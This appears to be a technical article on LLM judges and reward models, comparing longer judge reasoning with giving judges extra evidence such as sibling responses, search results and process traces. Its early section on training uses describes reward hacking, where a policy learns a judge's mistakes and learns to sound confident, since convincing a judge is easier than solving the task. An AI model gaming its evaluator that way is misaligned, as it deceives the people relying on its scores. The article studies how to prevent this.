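# Giving AI judges more information instead of more reasoning: comparison responses, external search and process traces

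## What a judge does and what counts as privileged information

In work on large language models, a judge is a model that reads another model's response and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two responses, or a written critique. The model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses an action in a given situation. Developers use judges to rank models and to filter synthetic training data. They also train policies directly on the verdicts, so the policy also learns the judge's mistakes.

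A developer can make a judge more accurate by letting it reason for longer before it gives a verdict, or by giving it more information, such as other responses to the same prompt, search results, or a record of how the policy arrived at its answer. Both take compute, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between them.

### What the verdict is for

Many tasks don't need a judge. A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests. Automatic metrics such as BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, score prose by comparing it with a reference text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that these metrics assume someone can formally define the target, and that they struggle with open-ended writing. Human graders handle such writing better, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. A language model can follow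 written grading instructions and apply them to any number of responses.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton call tasks that no program can check "fuzzy" in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post on the paper of the same name (2026). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They point out that even coding is partly fuzzy, since a good agent should write code that is maintainable as well as code that passes the tests. People can't grade long tasks at the speed training requires, because a single attempt can run to millions of tokens, the words and word-pieces that models read and write.

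Suppose a user asks a policy with a search tool when the public library in a small Ohio town opened and who paid for the building, and nobody has the right answer on file. In fact, Andrew Carnegie made a grant in 1911 and the library opened in 1913. The policy runs a couple of searches, opens a page or two and writes a confident paragraph saying that the library opened in 1911 and that Carnegie paid for it.

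In training, the policy would make several complete attempts at this question. Each attempt is a rollout. Suppose there are eight, of which five give 1913 and three give 1911, and a judge scores each one. Group-based training algorithms then compare each score with the group's average:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_8)

Here r_i is the reward for rollout i, and A_i is its advantage, which sets how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout's text. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation.) If the judge gives 1 to the five correct rollouts and 0 to the others, the mean is 0.625, so the correct rollouts get +0.375 each and the wrong ones −0.625. A judge that cannot tell the two years apart gives all eight the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Worse, a judge that favors confident prose will score the rollouts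 by tone, and the policy will learn to sound confident. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that convincing a judge is often easier than solving the task.

The other main use of a verdict is to choose which of the policy's responses the user receives, without changing the policy's weights. The policy writes several responses, and the user sees only the one the judge picks. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that random sampling plus direct self-verification, with the model checking its own candidates, was enough to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning performance above that of OpenAI's o1-Preview. A bad verdict in this setting affects only one answer, whereas in training it also affects responses to later prompts.

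Researchers usually call a judge a reward model when its output is the training reward, and a verifier when it decides whether an answer is correct. The same model can do both.

Judges also differ in how many responses they grade at once. A pointwise judge takes one response per call, a pairwise judge takes two and picks the better one, and a listwise judge takes a whole group. Grading the eight library rollouts takes eight pointwise calls, one listwise call, or 28 pairwise calls to compare every pair. The format also determines part of the information the judge has, since a pairwise judge always has a second response to compare with the first.

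### Two places to spend compute

You and colleagues write the ordinary judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

The response under evaluation is x, the verdict is ŷ, and C is the context supplied with the response. C normally includes the prompt and may also include a rubric (a written list of criteria for that prompt) or a reference answer (a response known to be correct or acceptable). A rubric for the library question might list two criteria, that the response gives the year of opening rather than the year of the grant and that it names the donor.

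This notation has no place for the text that many judges write before the verdict. *J1* (2025), a method that trains judges by reinforcement learning, makes that text explicit. Its main version takes a question and two responses and generates "thought tokens" followed by the preferred response. It can also withhold the reward unless the judge picks correctly with the two responses in either order, since order alone can sway a pairwise judge. With the thought tokens written as t, the function becomes:

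(t, ŷ) = J(x, C)

Compute can go into t, by letting the judge write more, or into C, by finding more for it to read. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, tests these separately. Some experiments vary the visual and textual input. Others hold the input fixed and let the judge think more or have several judges vote. In these fixed-input experiments, the gain from more thinking shrinks as the judge gets stronger.

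The distinction matters because the judge computes t from x and C. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes the limit using the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If C leaves out the one document that separates a right answer from a wrong one, no judge can recover the difference from its input, however capable it is. The judge may also remember relevant information from its training, but the paper describes this second source as partial and unreliable.

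In a real example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, understandably, since declining to guess is usually good behaviour. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price range per square foot. Kumar and colleagues call the judge without such material blind and the judge with it informed. These terms are useful for any kind of evidence, provided only the evidence changes and the model, instructions and scoring stay the same. A blind judge generally still sees the user's prompt, although in some of their tests it did not.

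### From a learner's advantage to a grader's

The evidence that makes a judge informed is often called "privileged information". The term predates language models and comes from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) traces the idea to the Afterword of the second edition of Vapnik's book *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, where Vapnik called it "hidden information".

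*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) defines privileged information as extra information, x*, that a teacher gives a learner only during training. An ordinary supervised learner trains on pairs (x, y), an example and its label. With privileged information, the learner trains on triplets (x, x*, y) but must then classify new examples from x alone. In one of the paper's cases, the learner predicts a patient's condition three weeks after an operation from what doctors know beforehand. Hospital records of past patients also include complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks, which can help the learner form its rule even though new patients have no such records yet. In another case, x is a biopsy image and x* is the pathologist's written report on it.

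Privileged information can in principle help a lot. Vapnik and Izmailov study support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary. Where the classes overlap, the machine also has to estimate an error allowance for every training example, and the upper bound on its error then falls with 1/√ℓ, for ℓ examples, instead of 1/ℓ. An ideal teacher who supplied the allowances would restore the faster rate. By Vapnik and Izmailov's estimate, 320 examples would then give a bound of the same order as 100,000 examples without the teacher. Real teachers do not know the allowances, so the learner estimates them from x*, and the size of the gain depends on how good the teacher's explanations are.

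*Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "privileged information", originally used for learners, to information that the grader has and the candidate models do not. In its example, a picture gives a wifi password as the value of an integral. The candidates have to read the picture and do the calculus, while the grader gets a caption, a worked solution and the password, so it only has to compare their answers with the correct one. The paper also lists rating guidelines, earlier human ratings, and annotations such as captions or audio transcripts as useful information for graders. With such help, ordinary models graded about as well as most specially tuned ones on a standard benchmark.

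Zhou and colleagues studied evaluation, where the grader's scores aren't used for training. When the scores are used as rewards, the setup again looks much like Vapnik's, because the extra information is available during training but not at deployment, when the policy answers alone. However, much less of that information reaches the policy. Vapnik's learner receives the pathologist's report itself, whereas the policy receives only a score influenced by the extra information.

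Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes the same approach in terms of the task. It starts from the fact that some problems, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to solve. Questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, may take hundreds of websites to answer, but a direct search can often confirm a proposed answer quickly. Preparation can widen this gap. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests makes code quick to check. Preparation sometimes helps less. If the request is "Name a Dutch soccer player", a checker with a list of famous players must still look up any name that isn't on it. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. On that view, an answer key is worth making even if only the judge sees it.

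Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei notes that anyone can propose in one sentence a diet that would take years to test. Long research reports written by a policy are much closer to the essay than to the sudoku, and nobody has prepared an answer key for them.

### Three substitutes for an answer key

A judge without an answer key can still have evidence beyond the answer itself. Three common kinds are other responses to the same prompt, external search results, and the process trace. This grouping is a convenient way to organize the literature, and it differs from Zhou and colleagues' list, which puts references and guidelines first. The library question illustrates all three.

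Contrastive responses are other responses to the same prompt. They already exist in training because the policy has just produced eight rollouts. A judge that reads only the paragraph dating the Carnegie library's opening to 1911 has no reason to object, since the year is plausible. Another response might date the grant to 1911 and the opening to 1913, which would reveal the disagreement and suggest that the first response confused the two events. The policy didn't have this information when it wrote the first paragraph, because it generates each rollout without seeing the others. However, all eight rollouts come from the same model, so they may share the same mistakes. If they all relied on the same careless tourism page, their agreement would be very weak evidence that the date was correct.

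External search lets the judge, or a system working for it, consult outside documents, such as the library's own history page to find the opening date. If the policy never read that page, the judge has information the policy lacked. You et al. give cases where search is hard to avoid, such as checking a claimed drug dosage against current prescribing information that the judge's training data may not contain. (They reserve the name "agentic" for judges that make such checks before deciding.) If a search returns exactly the pages the policy read, the judge has no advantage over the policy, but it still has more to go on than the answer alone.

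A process trace records how the policy produced a response, including its reasoning text, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The policy has already seen all of this, so the trace is privileged only in the sense that a judge with just the prompt and the answer would lack it. The trace for the 1911 answer might contain a snippet about Carnegie's grant and a line of reasoning that mistakes the grant for the opening. One of the 1913 answers might be a lucky guess, made without finding a page that supported it. Its text could be identical to that of a well-researched answer, so only the trace would reveal the guess. The same problem is serious in medicine, where *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that judges with only the final answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and that seeing the tool calls and returned patient records helped.

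Some writers would call only part of this information privileged. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* reserves the word for things that nobody knows how to produce from the problem and the solution alone, such as the official answer to a competition problem. It calls anything a system can generate for itself, including a critique or a chain of reasoning, "auxiliary". By that standard, sibling responses and the policy's own reasoning are auxiliary. Retrieved documents and the tool outputs in a trace are closer to privileged, because their content comes from outside the policy.

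The blog post applies the same data-processing inequality as Kumar and colleagues but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. If the problem and the solution together determine whether the solution is correct, auxiliary material adds no information about correctness. It can only reduce the judge's work, though that may help a great deal when the judge has limited compute. The two conclusions are compatible because the value of outside material depends on where the missing information is. A mathematical proof in principle contains everything needed to check it, so a critique or a rival proof saves work that the judge might also have done by examining the proof for longer. The library's opening date is in the town's records, so a judge that doesn't remember it from training has to get it from those records or from someone who has read them.

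## What longer reasoning can and cannot give a judge

A developer can spend more compute on a judge's reasoning by letting it write more before its verdict, by having it judge the same response many times and taking a vote, or by training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. All three methods can make a judge more accurate, and the clearest gains have been in mathematics and code, but none of them changes C, the material that comes with the response.

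### Longer reasoning and repeated verdicts

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, took language models that already reason at length and prompted them to act as judges, with no further training. The judge writes out its reasoning and then prints 1 for a correct response or 0 for an incorrect one, and the relative probability of those two tokens becomes the score. To make the judge reason more, they also had it check each step of a solution in a separate call that also included the earlier steps.

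The paper tests this on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems in which the judge has to find the first faulty paragraph, if there is one. An earlier version, *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (2025), reports detailed results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a judge with 32 billion parameters. It scored 75.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall, in a single pass over the whole solution, and 77.8 with a majority vote over eight passes. Checking each step separately scored 78.6 and used about as much compute as the eight passes, since the solutions average 7.56 steps. Combining step-by-step checks with voting raised the score to 82.8. QwQ-32B-Preview gained far more, going from 50.9 to 82.4. A 72-billion-parameter model that wasn't trained to reason at length scored 61.2 in a single pass.

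More accurate judges also picked better answers. With comparable compute, reasoning judges choosing among 8 candidate solutions beat non-reasoning judges choosing among 64 by 4.3 to 6.6 points. The non-reasoning judges had more correct solutions to choose from, but a larger pool is also more likely to contain a wrong solution that the judge rates highly. In this task, step-by-step checking alone did no better than judging the whole solution, although it used more compute. The step-by-step judge often rejected a step in a solution whose final answer was right. The researchers checked 90 such cases by hand and found a real error in the rejected step in 44.4% of them.

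Voting has a limit of its own. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on a particular response with probability p, independently each time. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a standard bound for a majority of n votes when p is above one half:

P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

At p = 0.6, the bound falls below 2% by 201 votes. At p = 0.4, by the same arithmetic, the majority of a large vote is almost always wrong. With more votes, accuracy over a set of responses therefore levels off at the share of responses that the judge gets right more often than not. If a judge accepts the 1911 answer about the Carnegie library in 60% of its passes because the year is plausible, a large vote will accept it nearly every time.

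A vote among different models can do better, since the models know different things and make different mistakes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) scored candidate answers with 33 reward models and judges of very uneven quality. Giving the better ones more weight picked out correct answers up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average. Learning those weights took a lot of labelled data, so the researchers also developed a method that estimates each model's accuracy mainly from how the models agree and disagree.

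### Training a judge to reason

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM for general requests, which often have no reference answer. The judge writes principles for the prompt, critiques each response against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. It is first fine-tuned, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 if it gives the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. To use more compute when judging, the developers sample several sets of principles and critiques and add up each response's scores.

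Averaged over several benchmarks, one sampled verdict scored 67.9, a vote over eight scored 70.6 and a vote over 32 scored 71.0, so going from eight samples to 32 added only 0.4 points. Part of the earlier gain came from cancelling noise that the sampling had introduced, since a single verdict with no random sampling, where the judge takes its most probable token each time, already scored 69.9. Adding a second trained model to discard poor critiques before the vote raised the 32-sample score to 72.8.

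Liu and colleagues also tested the principles separately, before training the judge. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o did no better with principles it had written itself (75.9) than with none (76.1). It reached 77.8 when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker judge, improved from 59.1 to 64.0 with its own principles and to 68.0 with the filtered ones. The filter used the correct answers, so some of that extra improvement came from information the judge did not have.

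The same problem affects any judge trained by reinforcement learning. Each reward depends on whether the judge's verdict matched a label, so information from the labels ends up in its weights, and a gain after training need not come from the reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) controls for this well by comparing two pairwise judges trained from the same base model on the same data, one to reason before choosing and the other, DirectJudge, to choose immediately. On the reasoning category of RewardBench, a standard test for judges, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 98.3 and DirectJudge 90.9. On the difficult chat comparisons, the reasoning judge scored 81.1 and DirectJudge 85.1. Over the whole benchmark, the reasoning judge was only 0.8 points ahead, and a vote over 16 verdicts added another 0.7. Raising the limit on how long the judge could reason improved accuracy at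 all three model sizes tested.

Rewarding a judge for writing more is less promising. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning, and its reasoning grew longer during training without a specific reward for length. They then added a reward of 0.2 for reasoning that exceeded 120 tokens, with a penalty for hitting the maximum length. Agreement with human preferences stayed at 78.28%, but F1 fell from 75.05 to 71.34. The 120-token threshold is so low that the experiment is weak evidence about long reasoning, but it suggests that padding doesn't help.

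### Where the gains level off

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, across three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases the researchers examined, reasoning did harm when the judge widened the scope of the evaluation and brought in irrelevant considerations.

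Other experiments vary how much a judge reasons. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tests graders of written proofs, and *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests judges of very long videos. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has judges estimate how close an agent is to finishing its task.

| Task | Judge | Change in reasoning | Result |
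|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens | agreement 0.840, unchanged |
| Proofs | GPT-OSS-120B | minimal to highest effort | agreement 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Long videos | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | minimal to low effort | accuracy 51.7% to 59.2% |
| Long videos | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | low to high effort | accuracy 59.2% to 59.7% |
| Agent progress | Qwen3-14B | off to on | error 0.424 to 0.349 |
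| Agent progress | gpt-oss-20b | low to medium effort | error 0.324 to 0.322 |

Judges usually do much better with some reasoning than with none, but adding more often doesn't help further. Extra reasoning changed ten of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 200 decisions about proofs, but the changes cancelled out, and the cost of the 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. GPT-OSS-120B improved a great deal on the same kind of task, though it began with almost no reasoning. The benefit can also depend on the prompt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied how judges miss omissions in AI-written clinical notes. On its measure of discrimination, a reasoning budget improved results by 0.101 with a plain prompt, but by only 0.013 with a carefully engineered one, which was within the margin of error. Perhaps the engineered prompt already led judges to make the checks that extra reasoning would have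 added.

A judge's accuracy can stop rising with longer reasoning because the judge has already drawn everything useful from its input, because it uses extra tokens poorly, or because the labels are too noisy to show an improvement. *PlaylistEval* attributes its plateau to the difficulty of finding the relevant evidence in the video. Giving the judge more detailed frames roughly doubled the cost and changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

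### Why reasoning cannot replace missing evidence

In one situation the curve has to be flat, however good the judge is. The argument goes as follows:

1. A verdict depends only on what the judge reads, what its weights hold, and chance.
2. Reasoning cannot add information about the outside world to these.
3. So where two situations look the same to the judge but deserve different verdicts, more reasoning cannot separate them.

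Premise 1 is hard to deny, because a language model has no other inputs. This holds even when a judge calls a search engine in the middle of its reasoning, since the results become part of what it reads. Training can also give a judge new information, but it does so by changing the judge's weights.

Premise 2 follows from the data-processing inequality. The mutual information between two quantities, I(A; B), is the amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let y be the correct verdict. Let E be everything the judge has to go on (the prompt, the response, any other context and the weights), and let t be everything it writes, including its own verdict. The judge produces t from E and some random numbers, so once E is fixed, t has no further connection with y. The inequality then says that

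I(y; t) ≤ I(y; E)

The proof is short. There are two ways to expand the information that E and t together carry about y, and they must give the same total:

I(y; E) + I(y; t | E) = I(y; t) + I(y; E | t)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(y; t | E) is what t adds about y for someone who already has E. That term is zero because t is connected with y only through E, and I(y; E | t) can't be negative. So I(y; t) can't be larger than I(y; E).

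*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies this to models that diagnose a student's misconceptions in algebra from a written answer. Suppose a student gives 4 as the value of 2². The student may understand powers, or may be multiplying the base by the exponent. Both routes lead to 4, so a model can write thousands of tokens about the answer without learning which one the student took. Asking for 3² would settle it, since one student would say 9 and the other 6. (The paper adds that none of this proves long reasoning makes a model overconfident, which is a question for experiments.)

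*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three sources of information loss. The input may lack relevant context, the model may represent the input imperfectly, and it may lose more information when it turns that representation into an answer. A better judge can reduce the last two losses, but the missing context limits how well any model can do with the same input.

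Reasoning can also lose information. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) analyzes systems that receive the evidence once and then work from their own earlier output. Each round can drop details that later rounds cannot restore. Going back to the evidence at each step avoids this. An ordinary judge can do so because the prompt and the response stay in its context, but rereading them adds no new information.

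### How a search can raise accuracy from 70% to 90%

Suppose a judge is given a large set of confident, plausible answers to local-history questions. 70% are correct, but nothing in the text or in the judge's memory separates these from the rest. The judge does best by accepting every answer, which makes it right 70% of the time. Rejecting some at random would lower its accuracy. The judge starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether each answer is correct, and an hour of reasoning does not reduce it. Despite its 70% accuracy, this judge would be useless as a source of training rewards because it gives every rollout the same score.

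Now let the judge search. Suppose it finds the deciding document 80% of the time and reads it correctly 95% of the time. When the search fails, it falls back on accepting the answer. Its accuracy becomes:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90

More generally, if a search succeeds with probability s, the judge reads the document correctly with probability a, and its accuracy without the document is b, searching raises its accuracy by s(a − b). Here that is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percentage points. Better reasoning helps again once the judge has the document, since a judge that never misread it would reach 94% accuracy.

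The calculation assumes that the judge knows when a search has failed. If failed searches turn up misleading pages and the judge's accuracy in those cases drops to 50%, its overall accuracy is 86%. Even if it got all of those cases wrong, it would still be right 76% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and experiments are needed to measure the real gaps between blind and informed judges.

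### What a limited reader can use

The main objection is that the inequality describes an ideal reader that has already drawn every conclusion its input allows, which real judges have not. Suppose a response contains the claim that 2,047 is prime. In the sense of the inequality, the judge has all the information it needs as soon as it reads the number. But a judge that answers at once may well accept the claim, since 2,047 is 2¹¹ − 1, and 31 and 127, which have the same form, are both prime. A few lines of division show that 2,047 is 23 × 89, so reasoning can correct the verdict without adding any information about the world.

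Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure of information that allows for this. They start with a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain size. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given X, is the average error of the best predictor in the set:

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[x](y), over all f in V

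Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true value y after reading x. The usable information in X about Y is how much reading X helps:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because processing X can turn it into a form that the predictors in V can use.

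Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power can work out the encrypted message from the plain text and vice versa, so both contain the same amount of ordinary information about, say, the message's topic. A program that can only process natural language can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message creates usable information without adding any ordinary information.

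A judge's reasoning can do the same. If V stands for the verdicts a model can reach in a single step, a written chain of reasoning may contain far more usable information than the response it discusses. Allowing more tokens amounts to enlarging V. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states that, in general, a larger set of procedures can't reduce the best accessible information, but no procedure can extract more than the inputs contain. The paper calls this inequality a starting point, "not a method-selection theorem", so a developer can't conclude from it alone that money spent on reasoning is wasted.

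The objection also weakens premise 3 in practice. Two responses may look the same to a judge because the input contains nothing that distinguishes them, or because the judge hasn't examined it closely enough to find the difference. The 70% ceiling holds only in the first case, and we can't tell from accuracy figures alone which case applies.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that the way a judge's work is divided matters. The researchers wanted a judge that rejects as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Taking more votes from GPT-OSS-120B improved the result only up to a point. Their system, OSVerify, instead splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each part and in the whole. The model then checks, in separate calls, whether each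 suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof, which is easier than finding an error somewhere in several pages.

On problems from the Putnam competition, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 38.4% with voting to 70.4% with OSVerify. On a research-level set it rose from 35.9% to 58.0%, and there OSVerify beat voting at every token budget tested. The judge had no reference solutions or formal proof checker, so voting had levelled off well below what a judge could achieve from the proofs alone. Further training of the error checker raised the figures to 89.6% and 62.3%, but the labels for that training relied on reference solutions, so this improvement drew on outside information. With stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers gave it. Experts confirmed the errors, which didn't overturn the papers'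 main conclusions.

Usable information also complicates the case for giving judges more evidence. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures how much a reader can get from one source beyond what it gets from another. This is a natural way to value a document for a particular judge. A document that settles a question may still be of little use to a judge that can't follow it. A hint can also help a lot without containing anything new. For example, a judge told that 23 divides 2,047 needs only one division instead of a search for a factor, a search that gets much harder as the numbers grow.

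### Short of thought or short of evidence

A rough test is to imagine an expert with unlimited time but only the material the judge reads. The judge needs more reasoning if the expert could settle the verdict, and more evidence if the expert would need outside information.

Longer reasoning can help a judge assess mathematical proofs, logic puzzles and contradictions within a document, because the judge already has the information it needs. The same is true of much of coding when the prompt gives the full specification, although running the code may be quicker than reasoning about it. Reasoning judges have gained most on these tasks. Longer reasoning can't supply opening dates, current prices or drug dosages unless the judge remembers them, and it can't show whether a cited page supports a claim if the judge doesn't have the page. As models remember more facts, reasoning alone will be enough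 for more tasks.

When the input is long, a judge can miss evidence it has been given. An expert with unlimited time could watch all the video in *PlaylistEval*, so the judge isn't strictly short of evidence, but writing more about what it has noticed doesn't help it find the rest. The OSVerify results suggest that compute may help more when the judge uses it to inspect the input piece by piece.

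An expert could think for a week about which of two chat replies people would prefer and still be guessing, because the expert doesn't know what those people value. A rubric or some past ratings would help. This may be why the reasoning judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* scored lower than DirectJudge on difficult chat comparisons, though a single benchmark category can't establish it.

Many of the tasks that developers most want to judge require both reasoning and outside information. With a long research report, the judge must identify the claims the conclusion depends on, check them against sources, and decide whether the conclusion follows. More reasoning helps with choosing the claims and following the argument, but it can't supply the sources. A flat accuracy curve doesn't show that a judge lacks information, since the voting curve for proofs flattened while there were still plenty of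 errors to find. Developers can test for missing information more directly by keeping the judge fixed and changing what it reads.

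## Experiments that change only what the judge is shown

Several studies run the same judge on the same responses with and without one piece of material. Most compare the gain with what a stronger judge would achieve, and only a few compare it with what the same judge gains by writing more before its verdict. The two comparisons can give different results, since a document could help more than a stronger judge but less than longer reasoning.

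### Guidelines, captions and worked solutions

In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou and colleagues added the material to the grader's prompt, usually under its own heading, and tested this on three benchmarks.

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, and the judge has to pick the response that people preferred. The researchers gave the judge rating guidelines as added material. For ordinary chat and safety prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro distilled the guidelines from 20 rated responses in each subset of the benchmark. For difficult chat and reasoning, the researchers wrote a guideline by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4%, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 82.1% to 88.0%. The gains were largest on difficult chat, at 9.1 points for Pro and 13.7 for Flash, compared with 4.3 and 2.8 on ordinary chat.

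Some of the guidelines came from rated examples in the same subsets used to test the grader, so the gain on new prompts could well be smaller.

Vibe-Eval has 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by an expert, and 100 of the questions are hard. Zhou and colleagues had about five people rate each pair of responses, then compared the grader's ratings with the average human rating. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The grader could get a caption of the image, a general guideline to prefer concise answers when they are correct, the reference answer, or any combination of these.

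| Material given to the grader | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Caption | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Caption and guideline | 0.357 | 0.385 |
| Reference | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference and caption | 0.508 | 0.582 |
| Reference and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

With the reference and the guideline, both graders exceeded the 0.55 that a single human rater reached. Pro's correlation tripled on the hard questions. However, the human raters also had the reference answers, so some of the improved agreement must come from people and grader using the same answers.

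The guideline alone added only 0.003 for Flash and 0.042 for Pro. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion of its limitations, which says that guidelines without references "substantially improved grading performance". The grader already had the image, so the caption mainly put the image's contents into a form the grader could use more easily, though the researchers also corrected the captions by hand.

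The third benchmark was the Olympiad part of MathOdyssey, 148 competition problems of which GPT-4 Turbo had solved about 10%. Experts compared 136 pairs of model-written solutions. When the five graders received the full reference solution, their correlation with the experts rose by 0.18 to 0.37, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.71. The lightweight models, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did better with the solution than any larger model did without it.

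A simple program that only checked the final answers reached 0.60, ahead of two of the five informed graders, so much of a worked solution's value may come from its final answer. A grader with unlimited time could also have solved the problems itself, so the solution saved it work. The RewardBench guidelines, by contrast, described what the raters value, which a grader could not have worked out on its own. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the work saved by having a solution explains why the gains were largest on hard items.

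The extra material didn't clearly help with every bias. Zhou and colleagues worked out what share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong verdicts on Vibe-Eval each bias could have produced by itself. With the material, the share fell from 73.3% to 63.6% for a preference for long answers and from 20.0% to 9.1% for a preference for markdown formatting, but rose from 43.3% to 45.5% for a preference for its own responses. Each figure is a share of the errors made in that condition, so Gemini may still have made fewer self-favoring errors with the material. For instance, the percentages would fit 13 self-favoring errors out of 30 without it and 5 out of 11 with it.

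### The same judge with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* makes this kind of comparison on seven public datasets. In the main experiments, Kumar and colleagues gave the blind judge a piece of AI-written text and a rubric naming the kinds of error to look for. The informed judge got the same prompt plus the source that the text had to be faithful to, such as a news article or a set of retrieved passages. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 10 times as much as Flash per token written and 17 times as much per token read.

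One of the datasets, LLM-AggreFact, consists of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues drew 1,100 of them from 11 sources and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

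In RAGTruth, annotators marked the faulty passages in answers that models had written from retrieved documents. The judge had to quote whatever it thought was wrong, and F1 measured how well the quotations overlapped with the marked text. Blind judges, which saw neither the documents nor the user's question, scored between 0.185 and 0.217, while informed judges, which saw the documents, scored between 0.336 and 0.476. Showing the blind judges the question changed their F1 by less than 0.02 in either direction, so its absence doesn't explain their low scores.

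The blind judge in the earlier example about the cost of a second floor missed an error, but blind judges more often flagged text that was correct. In RAGTruth answers that contained no errors, they flagged 73–80% of the text, while informed judges flagged 25–57%. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, blind Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also rejected 80% of the sound ones. When it was shown the article, it rejected 31% of the sound sentences and caught slightly fewer errors. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769, entirely because it rejected fewer sound sentences.

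If longer reasoning can't replace missing evidence, the source should help most with errors that a reader can't detect from the text alone. Before scoring anything, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for the error lies. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. Across all 49 categories, the rank correlation between how much of the evidence lay outside the text and how much the source helped was 0.646. Excluding two sets of translations out of English, where the source made the judge worse, reduces the correlation to 0.578.

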